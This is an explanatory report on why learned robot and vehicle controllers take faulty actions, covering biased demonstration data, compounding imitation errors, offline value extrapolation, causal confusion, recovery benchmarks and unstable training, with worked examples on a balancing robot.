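# Why learned controllers take faulty actions: biased data, insufficient training, and noise in sensing and actuation

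## What is a learned controller, and when is its action faulty?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands for motors, valves or other actuators, usually many times a second. Engineers have traditionally written the rule for choosing commands by hand, starting from a mathematical model of the machine. A learned controller instead uses a function, in most current work a neural network, whose internal numbers a computer adjusts during training until the commands do well on some measure. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for their results, and changes the network to increase the total reward. Researchers call the resulting function a policy.

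*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) lists self-driving vehicles, aerial delivery and mobile robot arms as typical applications of learned controllers. Engineers can model such machines only in part, and many of these machines work close to people. Learning helps with the parts engineers can't model, but it brings few guarantees. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of the guarantees each family of methods provides for the running machine. The entry for model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the machine's physics, is "none intrinsic".

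### The closed loop

Unlike an image classifier's outputs, a controller's outputs change its later inputs. The machine has a true state, which for a drone is its position, speed and tilt. Sensors measure that state imperfectly to produce an observation. The policy maps the observation to a commanded action, but the action the actuators execute may differ from it. The executed action and outside disturbances such as wind move the machine to its next state, and the cycle repeats. An error at one step therefore affects later observations.

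Control engineers write the loop as three equations, which Schoellig and colleagues give in this form:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))
y(t) = h(x(t), v(t))
u(t) = π(y(t))

Here x is the state, u the command, y the measurement, π the policy, w the disturbances to the machine and v the measurement noise. Reinforcement learning researchers describe the same system as a Markov decision process, with sets of states S and actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Brunke and colleagues point out that the equation for x(t+1) and the transition function are two ways of writing one model. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards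 less weight.

In a plain Markov decision process, the controller has access to the true state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, drop that assumption and add an observation function, which gives the probability of each reading in each state. Their motivating case is a robot that overshoots its turns in an office building and whose sensors sometimes misread a corridor as a corner. A policy that uses only the latest reading must take the same action in all places that look alike, so the robot needs some memory of earlier readings and actions. In one example, four squares lie in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts on one of these three with equal probability. An attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the robot west. After two attempts to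 move east without reaching the goal, the probability that the robot is on the easternmost square has risen from 0.33 to 0.74, although the readings never changed.

Neither model has a separate symbol for the executed action. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated control tasks, adds one. A disturbance turns the true state s into an observed state s̃, and the policy picks an action a based on s̃. A second disturbance turns a into the executed action ã, and the next state depends on s and ã. The disturbances can be random, like ordinary sensor noise, or adversarial, meaning that each value is chosen to do the most harm within a set range.

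A physical machine keeps moving while its controller chooses an action, although in theory it waits. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays video games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a joystick. The measured delay between the appearance of an image and the matching joystick signal was about 165 milliseconds, not counting the time a neural network would need to choose an action. By the time the action takes effect, the state that the camera captured is already out of date.

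A machine with a single state variable is enough to show how errors travel round the loop:

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t)

For example, x could be the lean of a balancing robot in degrees, with zero as upright, and u the correction from its motors. Without correction, the lean grows by 10% a step, so a lean of 1 degree passes 10 degrees at the 25th step. Suppose training has produced the policy u = −0.6 times the observed x. With a perfect sensor and perfect motors, the next lean is 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x, so the lean halves each step, and 1 degree shrinks to less than a thousandth of a degree after ten steps. More generally, with u = −kx the lean shrinks toward zero for any k between 0.1 and 2.1, because the factor 1.1 − k then lies between −1 and 1. Training can therefore produce a policy that keeps the robot up without finding the best one.

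### Three ways to train

Javed and colleagues distinguish three ways to apply reinforcement learning to robots. In the most familiar, the policy learns in a simulator, a program that imitates the robot and its surroundings, and engineers then copy it to the real robot. Simulated trials are cheap, falls cause no damage, and many simulations can run in parallel. But the policy learns the simulator's physics, including any errors in it.

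Training from recorded data uses a fixed set of runs, often with a human at the controls. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce the recorded action for each recorded situation. The demonstrator may also be another controller, such as one that plans ahead with a physical model at every step. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, and can in principle learn better behaviour than the recordings show. Neither method allows new trials, so if no recorded run includes a certain action in a certain state, the data contain no direct evidence of what that action would have led to.

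A policy can also learn on the machine itself, which requires neither a simulator nor human data. Javed and colleagues ran their joystick robot this way for about 145 hours on six games without human intervention. To get there, the team had to deal with worn plastic gears and loose screws, and add a preprogrammed reflex that stops a motor and cuts its torque for a millisecond when its current exceeds 1,200 milliamperes. A walking robot or a car can do more damage than a joystick when it fails during training. Training this way also matches the conditions of use only for that particular machine. On a second robot of the same build, the trained policies did worse in all six games.

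### Failures and faulty actions

A controller fails when it breaches a requirement set by its designers. Brunke and colleagues write safety requirements as constraints on the state (a car stays in its lane), the commands (a motor stays within its limits), or stability (the motion settles towards a desired path). A hard constraint must hold at every step, a probabilistic one must hold with at least a stated probability, and a soft one only carries a penalty for violations. For the balancing robot, we assume a hard constraint that it never leans more than 10 degrees either way.

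Some requirements concern safety and others only the task. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robot policies in simulated copies of real settings, checks the two separately because a robot can act dangerously while completing its task, or abandon the task to stay safe. It also separates out runs in which the robot never encountered the planted hazard, because those runs aren't evidence that it can handle the hazard safely.

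A failure does not by itself show that the controller did anything wrong. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, object to earlier testing methods on this ground: if the failure was unavoidable, the policy is not to blame, and only the existence of a better alternative policy turns bad behaviour into a defect. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, apply the idea to single decisions. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, later restated the definitions more simply, starting from a set of fail states, such as "the car has hit the wall". For a policy π, the value V(s) of a state s is

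- 1, if s is a fail state;
- otherwise, the largest value among all the states to which π's action in s can lead.

So V(s) is 0 only if following π from s cannot lead to failure. A state is safe if at least one policy gives it a value of 0, and unsafe otherwise. A fault is an action taken in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one.

An unsafe state in this sense can come well before the crash. Jain and colleagues contrast a car struck by an object, which no driving could have prevented, with a car that accelerates towards a wall. In the second case, every earlier state from which the wall was avoidable counts as a defect of the policy, including the one 27 steps earlier, when the car turned a corner. The fault, however, is the decision after which nothing could guarantee a stop in time. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives an example from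 Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which a cart on a short track has to balance a pole. In one group of failed runs, the pole leaned so far that only a push to the right could hold it up, but that push took the cart over the border, so the mistake came before the last action.

The strict definition requires certainty about safety, which is rarely possible when a machine is subject to noise. If the wind has even a tiny probability of blowing arbitrarily hard, no state guarantees safety, so no action counts as a fault. A graded definition is more useful for physical controllers. Under it, an action is faulty if it leads to a breach of the safety requirement, or makes one more likely, when a safer action was available.

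On this reading, faulty actions and failures can each occur without the other. When the balancing robot leans 4 degrees, the policy should command −2.4. If it takes the faulty action of commanding +2.4 instead, the lean grows to 6.8 degrees. If the policy then works normally, the lean drops to 3.4 and then 1.7, and nobody notices the fault. A second command with the wrong sign would have increased the lean to 11.6 degrees and caused a failure. The robot can also fail after a correct action. Suppose it is perfectly upright and correctly commands zero, but someone shoves it 12 degrees to one side within a single step. It fails, though without warning of the shove, no other action would have had a better chance of preventing this. Anyone who counts failures to measure faulty actions will therefore miss some of them and wrongly attribute to the controller some events outside its control.

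An action can be faulty even if it was right on the evidence available, because physical safety depends on the action's effect. If the tilt sensor reads 0 while the robot leans 8 degrees, a command of 0 is right on the evidence but lets the robot keep falling. The action is faulty, and the fault originates in the sensor rather than the policy. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which deals with software agents rather than machines, counts a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. That standard is fair for a decision-maker but too lenient for a machine with bad sensors. A sound command can also lead to a faulty action when execution is unreliable. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) models this by assigning to each chosen action the sequences of actions that may actually result,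 with their probabilities. A sequence may be empty, as when a command has no effect.

### Where training and use can differ

Many explanations of faulty actions appeal to distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. The term is loose, and Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, tie it to the loop. They write the joint probability of everything that happens in one step as a product:

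p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The letters stand for state, observation, action, next state and reward. Each factor has its own mechanism, and a shift, in their sense, occurs only if at least one mechanism changes. Training and use can therefore differ in five places.

| Place | What changes | Example on the balancing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | How likely each state is at the start of an episode | Training always began near upright; in use, people switch the robot on while it leans 8 degrees |
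| Observation | The reading that a given state produces | A knock leaves the tilt sensor reading 2 degrees too high |
| Execution of the policy | The action that the same trained network produces | Rounding the network's numbers for a small chip turns −0.6x into −0.5x |
| Dynamics | Where a given action leads from a given state | A heavier load makes the uncontrolled lean grow by 20% a step |
| Reward | The score for a given transition | The same movement earns a different score, which affects only a controller that is still learning |

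The starting state is a separate factor only at the beginning of an episode; after that, each state comes from the dynamics of the previous step. Anyone who claims that a controller is robust needs to specify where the change occurs, because no single method coped best with every kind of change in the comparisons that Wibowo and colleagues report. They leave open the harder problem of working back from a bad outcome to the mechanism that changed. Badly chosen rewards and deliberate attacks can also make a controller unsafe, but they are separate subjects that this report does not cover.

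The ordinary causes of faulty actions fit this scheme only in part. With a sensor error v and an actuator error d, the balancing robot follows

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) − 0.6 (x(t) + v(t)) + d(t) = 0.5 x(t) − 0.6 v(t) + d(t)

Sensor noise enters through the observation, and the policy multiplies it by 0.6 before passing it to the motors. Actuator noise enters after the policy, so it reaches the state in full. Wibowo and colleagues classify actuator noise under dynamics because their *a* denotes the action before the noise. They reserve the policy execution category for changes such as lower numerical precision or different computing hardware. Gu and colleagues put disturbances to the action in a separate category, so the same experiment can have different labels in the two schemes.

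Noise is a shift only if it differs between training and use. If a robot learns with a noisy tilt sensor and then works with an equally noisy one, there is no shift, but v still displaces the robot at every step.

Biased data and insufficient training affect the policy itself, here the number 0.6, so they are not shifts in this sense. A policy fitted almost entirely to leans under 5 degrees may return a good correction at 3 degrees and nearly anything at 8, even on the same robot and sensors it trained with. Wibowo and colleagues state that a gap between what a dataset covers and what the learned policy does is a consequence of learning, as long as every mechanism in the loop stays the same. An exception is bias in how training episodes began, because the starting states then differ between training and use. Otherwise, comparing the machine in training with the machine in use can show no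 difference even though the controller lacks a sound response to states it will eventually reach.

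## How does biased training data lead to wrong actions?

Training data are biased when some states or actions appear in them much more or less often than the controller will meet or need them in use. Often this happens because the demonstrator was good. A skilled driver rarely drifts out of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of steering back. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a vehicle that did not avoid obstacles well enough, partly because its training data contained fewer such situations than examples of driving in open space. Its errors could then grow, because the policy had never learned how to recover.

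### How copying errors compound

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats copying as a prediction problem. Prediction methods normally assume that the data met in use come from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption fails in a closed loop because the policy's actions determine what it observes next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors compound as a result.

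Without correction, the balancing robot's lean again grows by 10% a step. An expert keeps the lean under 5 degrees by commanding u = −0.6x, and a network copies this almost perfectly over that range. The recordings contain no larger leans, so we assume the network outputs about 0 for them. If the network once gives a command with the wrong sign, as in the earlier example, the lean goes from 4 to 6.8 degrees. The expert would have reduced it at the next step, but under the network it keeps growing and passes the 10-degree limit five steps later.

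The general argument needs only two quantities. Let an episode last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the policy passes through the same states as the expert. The probability that a first mistake happens somewhere in the episode is therefore at most Tε. After that mistake, ε tells us nothing about the policy's behaviour, because it was measured in other states. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T of them. The expected cost in excess of the expert's is then at most

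Tε × T = T²ε

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10, a tenth of the maximum episode cost. If each mistake affected only one step and the policy then acted as the expert would, the excess cost would be Tε = 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks do reach the bound. Suppose the policy errs at the first step in 10% of episodes and makes no other mistakes in the expert's states. Its average error rate over 100 steps is then 0.001. If an episode that starts wrongly never recovers, it incurs a loss of 100, so the average excess loss across all episodes is 10. If the same mistakes are spread evenly over the episode, the excess falls to about 5, because later mistakes affect fewer steps.

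### Collecting corrections where the policy goes wrong

More recordings of good driving do little about this, since they come from the same states as before. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, gathers examples from the states the learned policy reaches:

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
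3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the engineers keep the policy that did best in validation. Its error rate is now measured on the states it visits itself, so the bound becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can quickly repair any mistake, u is small. With u = 1 and the numbers above, the excess is back to 0.1. But u can be as large as T when one wrong action can ruin the whole episode, and the guarantee is then no better than the T²ε bound for plain copying.

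Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two computer games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a simple controller steered from a 25 by 19 pixel image. Additional laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the copied policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings contained no examples of what to do directly in front of one.

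Step 2 of DAgger puts a partly trained policy in control. A fall does no damage in a racing game, but it can damage a physical machine. The expert can reduce this risk by making some of the decisions in the early rounds. The expert also has to label every visited state, and the number of rounds the guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to T. In its basic form, DAgger gives every disagreement with the expert the same weight, whether in the middle of a wide road or at the edge of a cliff.

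A simulator can replace some of the expert's work. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, observe that demonstrations show a policy how to succeed but not where success gives way to failure. They ran a robot-arm policy in a simulated copy of its workspace, where a program read the true positions of all objects and marked the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong. Training then moved the policy away from the actions taken at that stage. On the physical arm, the policy then succeeded in 84.4% of 90 runs under familiar conditions and in 72.2% of 90 runs with new lighting, backgrounds and object positions. A standard reinforcement learning method that received only success or failure scored 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points lower. These gaps are three and four runs out of 90, too small to establish that marking the stage helped.

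### When the length of the task matters

The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead examines how many demonstrations a good policy needs, and finds that the length of the task can matter much less than the bound suggests. It measures error by the probability ρ that the policy and expert choose differently at least once in a run. The two pass through the same states until they first differ, so ρ is the same whichever is in control. The policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most R × ρ, where R is the range of total reward in a run.

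The training rule they study is the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. With n demonstrations from an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies training can choose from. T does not appear. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than to its square. The result assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert, and that the same network serves all steps, as it does in nearly all practical work. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, with the square root of n. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did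 not increase with the length of the episode.

The argument depends on the policy matching the expert's action exactly. A policy that chooses between "left" and "right" can do that, but a motor command is continuous. A network that commands −2.39 where the expert commanded −2.40 has already deviated, so ρ is 1 from the first step and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that even on some machines that damp out disturbances by themselves, every smooth, deterministic policy trained only on the expert's recordings has an error in use that exceeds the error achievable on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The result holds for any training method that uses only those recordings, including offline reinforcement learning.

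The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to tell which pair it has. Each expert stabilises its own machine but would destabilise the other. Sending no commands would be safe on both machines, but it would not reproduce what the experts do. Any policy that copies the recordings well therefore destabilises one of the machines. In a simulation of such a machine, behaviour cloning eventually did worse than random commands or no commands at all. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and improved further when they executed chunks of four or eight actions before taking the next observation.

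For machines that are unstable without control, such as the balancing robot, no method that relies on expert recordings alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. Spread in the data helps. Suppose the expert is so steady that every recording shows a lean of 0 and a command of 0. The policy u = −0.6x fits these recordings perfectly, but so does u = −0.05x, under which the lean grows by 5% a step. A disturbance of 0.01 degrees then grows past 1 degree after 95 steps and 10 degrees after 142. Recordings that include leans of several degrees would rule this policy out. Simchowitz and colleagues proved more generally that if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough, plain behaviour cloning limits how much errors compound, even on a machine that only the expert's control keeps stable.

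These are worst cases on specially constructed machines. The simulated walking robot also takes continuous commands, and its errors did not grow with the length of the task. But narrow recordings do cause problems on physical robots. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two general-purpose robot policies on 20 to 50 successful demonstrations per task. One picked up and placed objects in 71.9% of trials, but its success rate fell sharply when the arm started from a pose outside the recordings.

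### Values for actions nobody tried

Offline reinforcement learning adds another route to wrong actions. Most of its methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the expected sum of discounted rewards after action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards a target computed from one recorded step:

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ possible in s′. The recordings contain s′ but may not contain the action with the highest estimate there. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting error "extrapolation error".

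Suppose the balancing robot earns 1 for every step it stays up, with γ = 0.9. The most any policy can earn is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The error then develops as follows:

1. At a lean of 4 degrees, the recordings contain only commands between −3 and −1. The network's estimates for these are close to the true value of 10.
2. Nobody has tried a command of +6, which would take the robot past 10 degrees at once and so has a true value of 0. The network has to extrapolate, and its estimate happens to be 14.
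3. The maximum picks out the 14. The target for the step before becomes 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6 instead of 10, and the one before that becomes 13.24. The error has now spread to states that the recordings cover well.
4. The finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate. At 4 degrees it commands +6, and the robot falls.

The training targets use the highest of the network's value estimates for the possible commands, so an estimate that is too high can raise a target, while one that is too low is usually ignored. The targets therefore come out too high even if the network's errors average out to zero. When a robot learns by trial and error, it tries the overrated command, falls, and receives a poor reward, which lowers the estimate. Training on a fixed dataset lacks this correction because the robot never tries the command.

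Conservative methods keep the policy close to the data. The 2018 paper proposes batch-constrained learning, which allows only actions similar to those recorded in similar states. In the example, the highest estimate among commands between −3 and −1 would then be 10. Other methods leave every action available but lower the estimates for actions that are rare in the data. A penalty of 5 would reduce the 14 to 9, so the policy would again choose a recorded command.

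*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) used Atari games to compare methods that learn only from recorded data, with recordings from a single policy per game. The existing algorithms it tested generally did worse than the policy that had produced the recordings. A batch-constrained method, which stays close to the recorded commands, did best, and the strongest algorithms were the ones with stable value estimates. But if every recorded command in some state was poor, the constraint excludes the good one, and in a state far from all recordings, the method has no suitable data to follow.

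### Cues that merely accompany the right action

A dataset can cover the right states and still lead to a wrong rule if something irrelevant regularly accompanies the right action. For example, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that cars in simulation sometimes stopped and never moved again, which it calls the inertia problem. The usual explanation is that a stopped car in the recordings nearly always stays stopped the next moment.

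Suppose a car is recorded at ten frames a second while it waits 30 seconds at a red light. The driver stays stopped in the first 299 frames and moves off in the last one. The rule "if the speed is zero, stay" is right in 99.7% of these frames without using the traffic light at all. Once a policy that has learned this rule is driving, a stopped car stays stopped, because zero speed produces a command to stay and that command keeps the speed at zero.

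More recordings of the same kind strengthen the association. In the 2019 tests, the share of episodes that ended with the car stuck rose with the amount of training data. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts a case of inertia when a car has stood still for the last 8 seconds before time runs out. It found that other traffic could get the car moving again, because the image changes when a vehicle ahead moves off. Training part of the network explicitly to predict whether the car should stop or go removed most of the failures, but some remained at traffic lights.

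de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general problem. Behaviour cloning fits whatever predicts the expert's action, whether or not it caused that action. Giving the network more information can therefore make the policy worse, an effect they found in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings.

The previous action often misleads a learned policy, because an expert's successive actions resemble each other. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) notes that an ordinary imitation policy given the previous action as an input will learn to copy it. The balancing robot is an extreme case. When the expert controls it, the lean halves at each step, so the command halves too. A network that receives its previous command could learn to output half of it. This rule fits every undisturbed recording exactly but ignores the tilt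 sensor. If someone pushes the upright robot to 3 degrees, the previous command was 0, so the next command and all later ones are also 0, and the robot passes 10 degrees 13 steps later.

Ordinary tests can miss a faulty rule learned from biased data. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to pick up a coffee cup that is always next to a bowl during training, so it may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. If the cup is also next to the bowl in the test, this doesn't lower the robot's success rate.

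Finding the true cause requires breaking the association. de Haan and colleagues propose doing this by letting the policy act in the environment or by asking the expert about selected cases. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), they first train policies for many different assumptions about which inputs matter, then use these interventions to find the assumption that holds. With camera images, there are too many assumptions to try them all. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) works with 153,600 image features, which gives 2 to the power of 153,600 possible selections. Its method searches for a good selection during training, and the resulting policy generalised better than the same kind of policy without the search.

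### Bias in data that the controller collects itself

A controller that learns by trial and error can test a doubtful action and correct its estimate, but its data can still be biased by the states designers choose for the start of each episode. If the balancing robot always starts upright, large leans appear in the data only when the policy fails to prevent them, which is rare for a good policy (the next section covers such rare states).

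Many methods also store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so the contents of the buffer influence what the controller learns. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave a pretrained robot policy a single demonstration of a new task and let it practise. In some cases the policy initially succeeded in only 2% to 5% of attempts, so the buffer filled mostly with failures. Learning can collapse when failures outnumber successes this heavily. The researchers therefore keep successful attempts in a second buffer and sample them more often than they occur.

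Giving extra weight to successful attempts replaces one bias with another, deliberately chosen one. On a noisy machine, the same action may succeed once and fail the next time by chance, so the extra weight can make a risky action look safer than it is. Kowshik and colleagues also gradually widened the range of starting states during practice. The policy then coped with more object positions without further demonstrations, although situations that required a new way of handling the object remained difficult.

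### Tests that start after something has gone wrong

If demonstrations contain few recoveries, policies trained on them should do much worse once a task has gone off course. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure this for imitation-based manipulation policies, which control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. All tests in both benchmarks were run in simulation.

In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 disturbed situations in each of two simulated task collections, LIBERO and RoboTwin, and kept 200 of each for testing. All the RoboTwin situations come from failed runs by robot policies. Of the 200 LIBERO test situations, 42 also come from such runs, 127 from random changes to the robot's commands during the first 150 steps, and 31 from human operators. The simulator recreates a situation by replaying the recorded commands up to the chosen moment. The policy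 under test then takes over and has to finish the original task. The table gives the LIBERO results.

| Policy | Success from the usual start | Success from a disturbed state (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% (32.7–43.2) |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% (59.2–69.5) |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% (40.9–52.7) |
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% (41.6–54.6) |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% (45.7–58.4) |
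| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% (47.8–60.1) |

All six policies succeeded at least 85.17% of the time from the usual start, but none recovered in more than 64.40% of disturbed cases. UnifoLM, which scored highest from the usual start, recovered in fewer than half. On RoboTwin, the best policy scored 83.75% from the usual start and 59.50% from disturbed states.

These recovery rates do not show how often robots recover in practice, because Li and colleagues excluded the easiest and hardest situations. They had four reference policies attempt each situation five times, and kept a situation only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded.

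On RoboTwin, policies recovered in only 15.24% to 19.82% of attempts from states that their own failed runs had produced, while the best of the other policies recovered in 58.06% to 70.27% of attempts from the same states. Some of this gap is expected because each policy had already failed once from its own states. But the other policies' success shows that better actions were available, so many of these failures were due to the policy rather than to an unrecoverable state.

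Two further experiments on LIBERO are consistent with compounding errors. When π0.5 took control 30 steps before the chosen moment, when less deviation had built up, its success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. The rate also rose from 64.4% to 71.2% when a second controller trained on other policies' successful recoveries acted for the first 30 steps.

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only failures that arose while robot policies were carrying out tasks, with no disturbances added. An AI model that analyses video located the moment of failure in each run, which gave 2,178 situations at four levels of difficulty. These range from retrying a failed action, such as a missed grasp, to clearing away an obstruction that the original instruction never mentioned. Across six policies and four groups of tasks, success rates ranged from 7.4% to 56.9% at the easiest level and from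 0% to 12.4% at the hardest.

Policies also became less likely to recover as the number of actions they executed between observations rose from 4 to 32. This qualifies the benefit that Simchowitz and colleagues found in executing actions in chunks. Chunks limit how often a flawed policy can react to its own errors, which helps on a machine that settles by itself. But when an object slips from the gripper, the robot has to pick it up again, and it reacts late if it is in the middle of a long chunk.

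To supply the missing data, Liu and colleagues added 3,184 recoveries, which four operators had recorded by remote control, to the training of two policies. GR00T N1.5 improved from 17.8% to 21.2% on the recovery tests, but only from 86.5% to 87.2% on the ordinary tasks, even though it also makes mistakes there that it could recover from. OpenVLA-OFT also got better at recovery, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 97.1% to 96.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that being able to act from a failed state may not be enough if the policy does not detect, during a task, that something has gone wrong.

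## Why does a controller with a good average score fail in rare states?

Engineers usually monitor training by averaging the return, the total reward in an episode, over many episodes. This average weights each situation by how often it arises, so a policy can score well while handling a rare situation badly. For example, the robot-arm policies succeeded from the usual start but often failed after a disturbance.

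People call such a policy insufficiently trained, which can mean two things. The whole policy may not have settled, so that another training run, or one more update to the same network, would noticeably change its behaviour. This is the case if the balancing robot's correction factor k, in u = −kx, still jumps between 0.3 and 1.5 from one update to the next. Or the policy may have settled everywhere except in states that rarely came up in training. For example, it may reliably command −0.6x below 5 degrees, when a lean of 8 degrees came up only twice in training. Both policies keep the robot up in an ordinary episode, because any k between 0.1 and 2.1 shrinks the lean.

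### Policies that have not settled

Two runs of the same training program can produce different policies if they use different random seeds. The seed is a number that determines the network's initial values, the actions it tries and the order in which it learns from the results. One developer surveyed in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) complained that performance "may greatly vary from one seed to another". Because of this variation, *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to test such programs, trained every controller ten times.

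Controllers can differ greatly in safety. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested five agents that drove a simulated car round randomly generated tracks. The best hit a wall about once in 2,700 episodes and the worst about once in 200.

A policy can also change a great deal within one training run. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much difference a single update makes. They trained simulated walking and running bodies with three common reinforcement learning algorithms, using 20 seeds for each, and saved ten checkpoints (copies of the network) from every run. This gave 600 policies for each body. They then treated each policy as follows:

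1. Make 1,000 altered copies, each one ordinary training update away from the original. The copies differ because each update uses a different batch of experience.
2. Run every copy for up to 1,000 steps from the same starting state.
3. Compare the returns.

The simulator and the copies were deterministic, so any difference in return came from the update. Policies with the same average return differed widely in how spread out their returns were. For some policies, up to about 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its most common value.

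Rahn and colleagues then compared successful and failing copies of the same policy. In nearly all pairs, the two copies collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing copy made a sudden misstep. The failing copies had therefore kept most of their skill. A two-legged walker fell, which ended the episode. A running body got stuck in a position that earned little reward, and only sometimes recovered. In a one-legged hopping task, a policy prone to such failures moved with a curved gait that was sometimes faster, while a more stable policy with a similar return hopped upright.

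Two policies for the balancing robot can earn the same score even if one is much closer to instability. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps, the robot starts at a lean of 1 degree, and each step upright earns 1. With k = 0.6 the lean halves at every step, and with k = 0.11 it shrinks by only 1%, but both policies earn the full 500. If an update then lowers k by 0.02, the first policy hardly changes, but the second now has k = 0.09, so the lean grows by 1% a step and passes 10 degrees at step 232, which cuts the return by more than half.

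These percentages are shares of updates, not episodes, so they do not mean that a finished policy falls in one episode out of ten. The network stops changing when training ends, but engineers who stop at a step fixed in advance get whichever version the last update happened to produce. Rahn and colleagues advise against automatically using the final policy of a training run. They also tried estimating, before accepting an update, how badly the policies one further update away would do in the worst cases, and rejecting the update if those cases had become worse. Within 40 updates, this made sudden drops less likely than under ordinary training, but it requires many trial runs for every update.

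In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) looked for a method that needs less computation. They used PPO, a common algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return. PPO makes an action more likely if it does better than the critic predicted. Jabs and colleagues had the critic predict a range of possible returns, and reduced the credit for actions in states where that range included extreme outcomes. The table gives the spread (standard deviation) of the return after one update, averaged over ten seeds.

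| Simulated body | Ordinary PPO | PPO with rejected updates | PPO with a penalty on extreme outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

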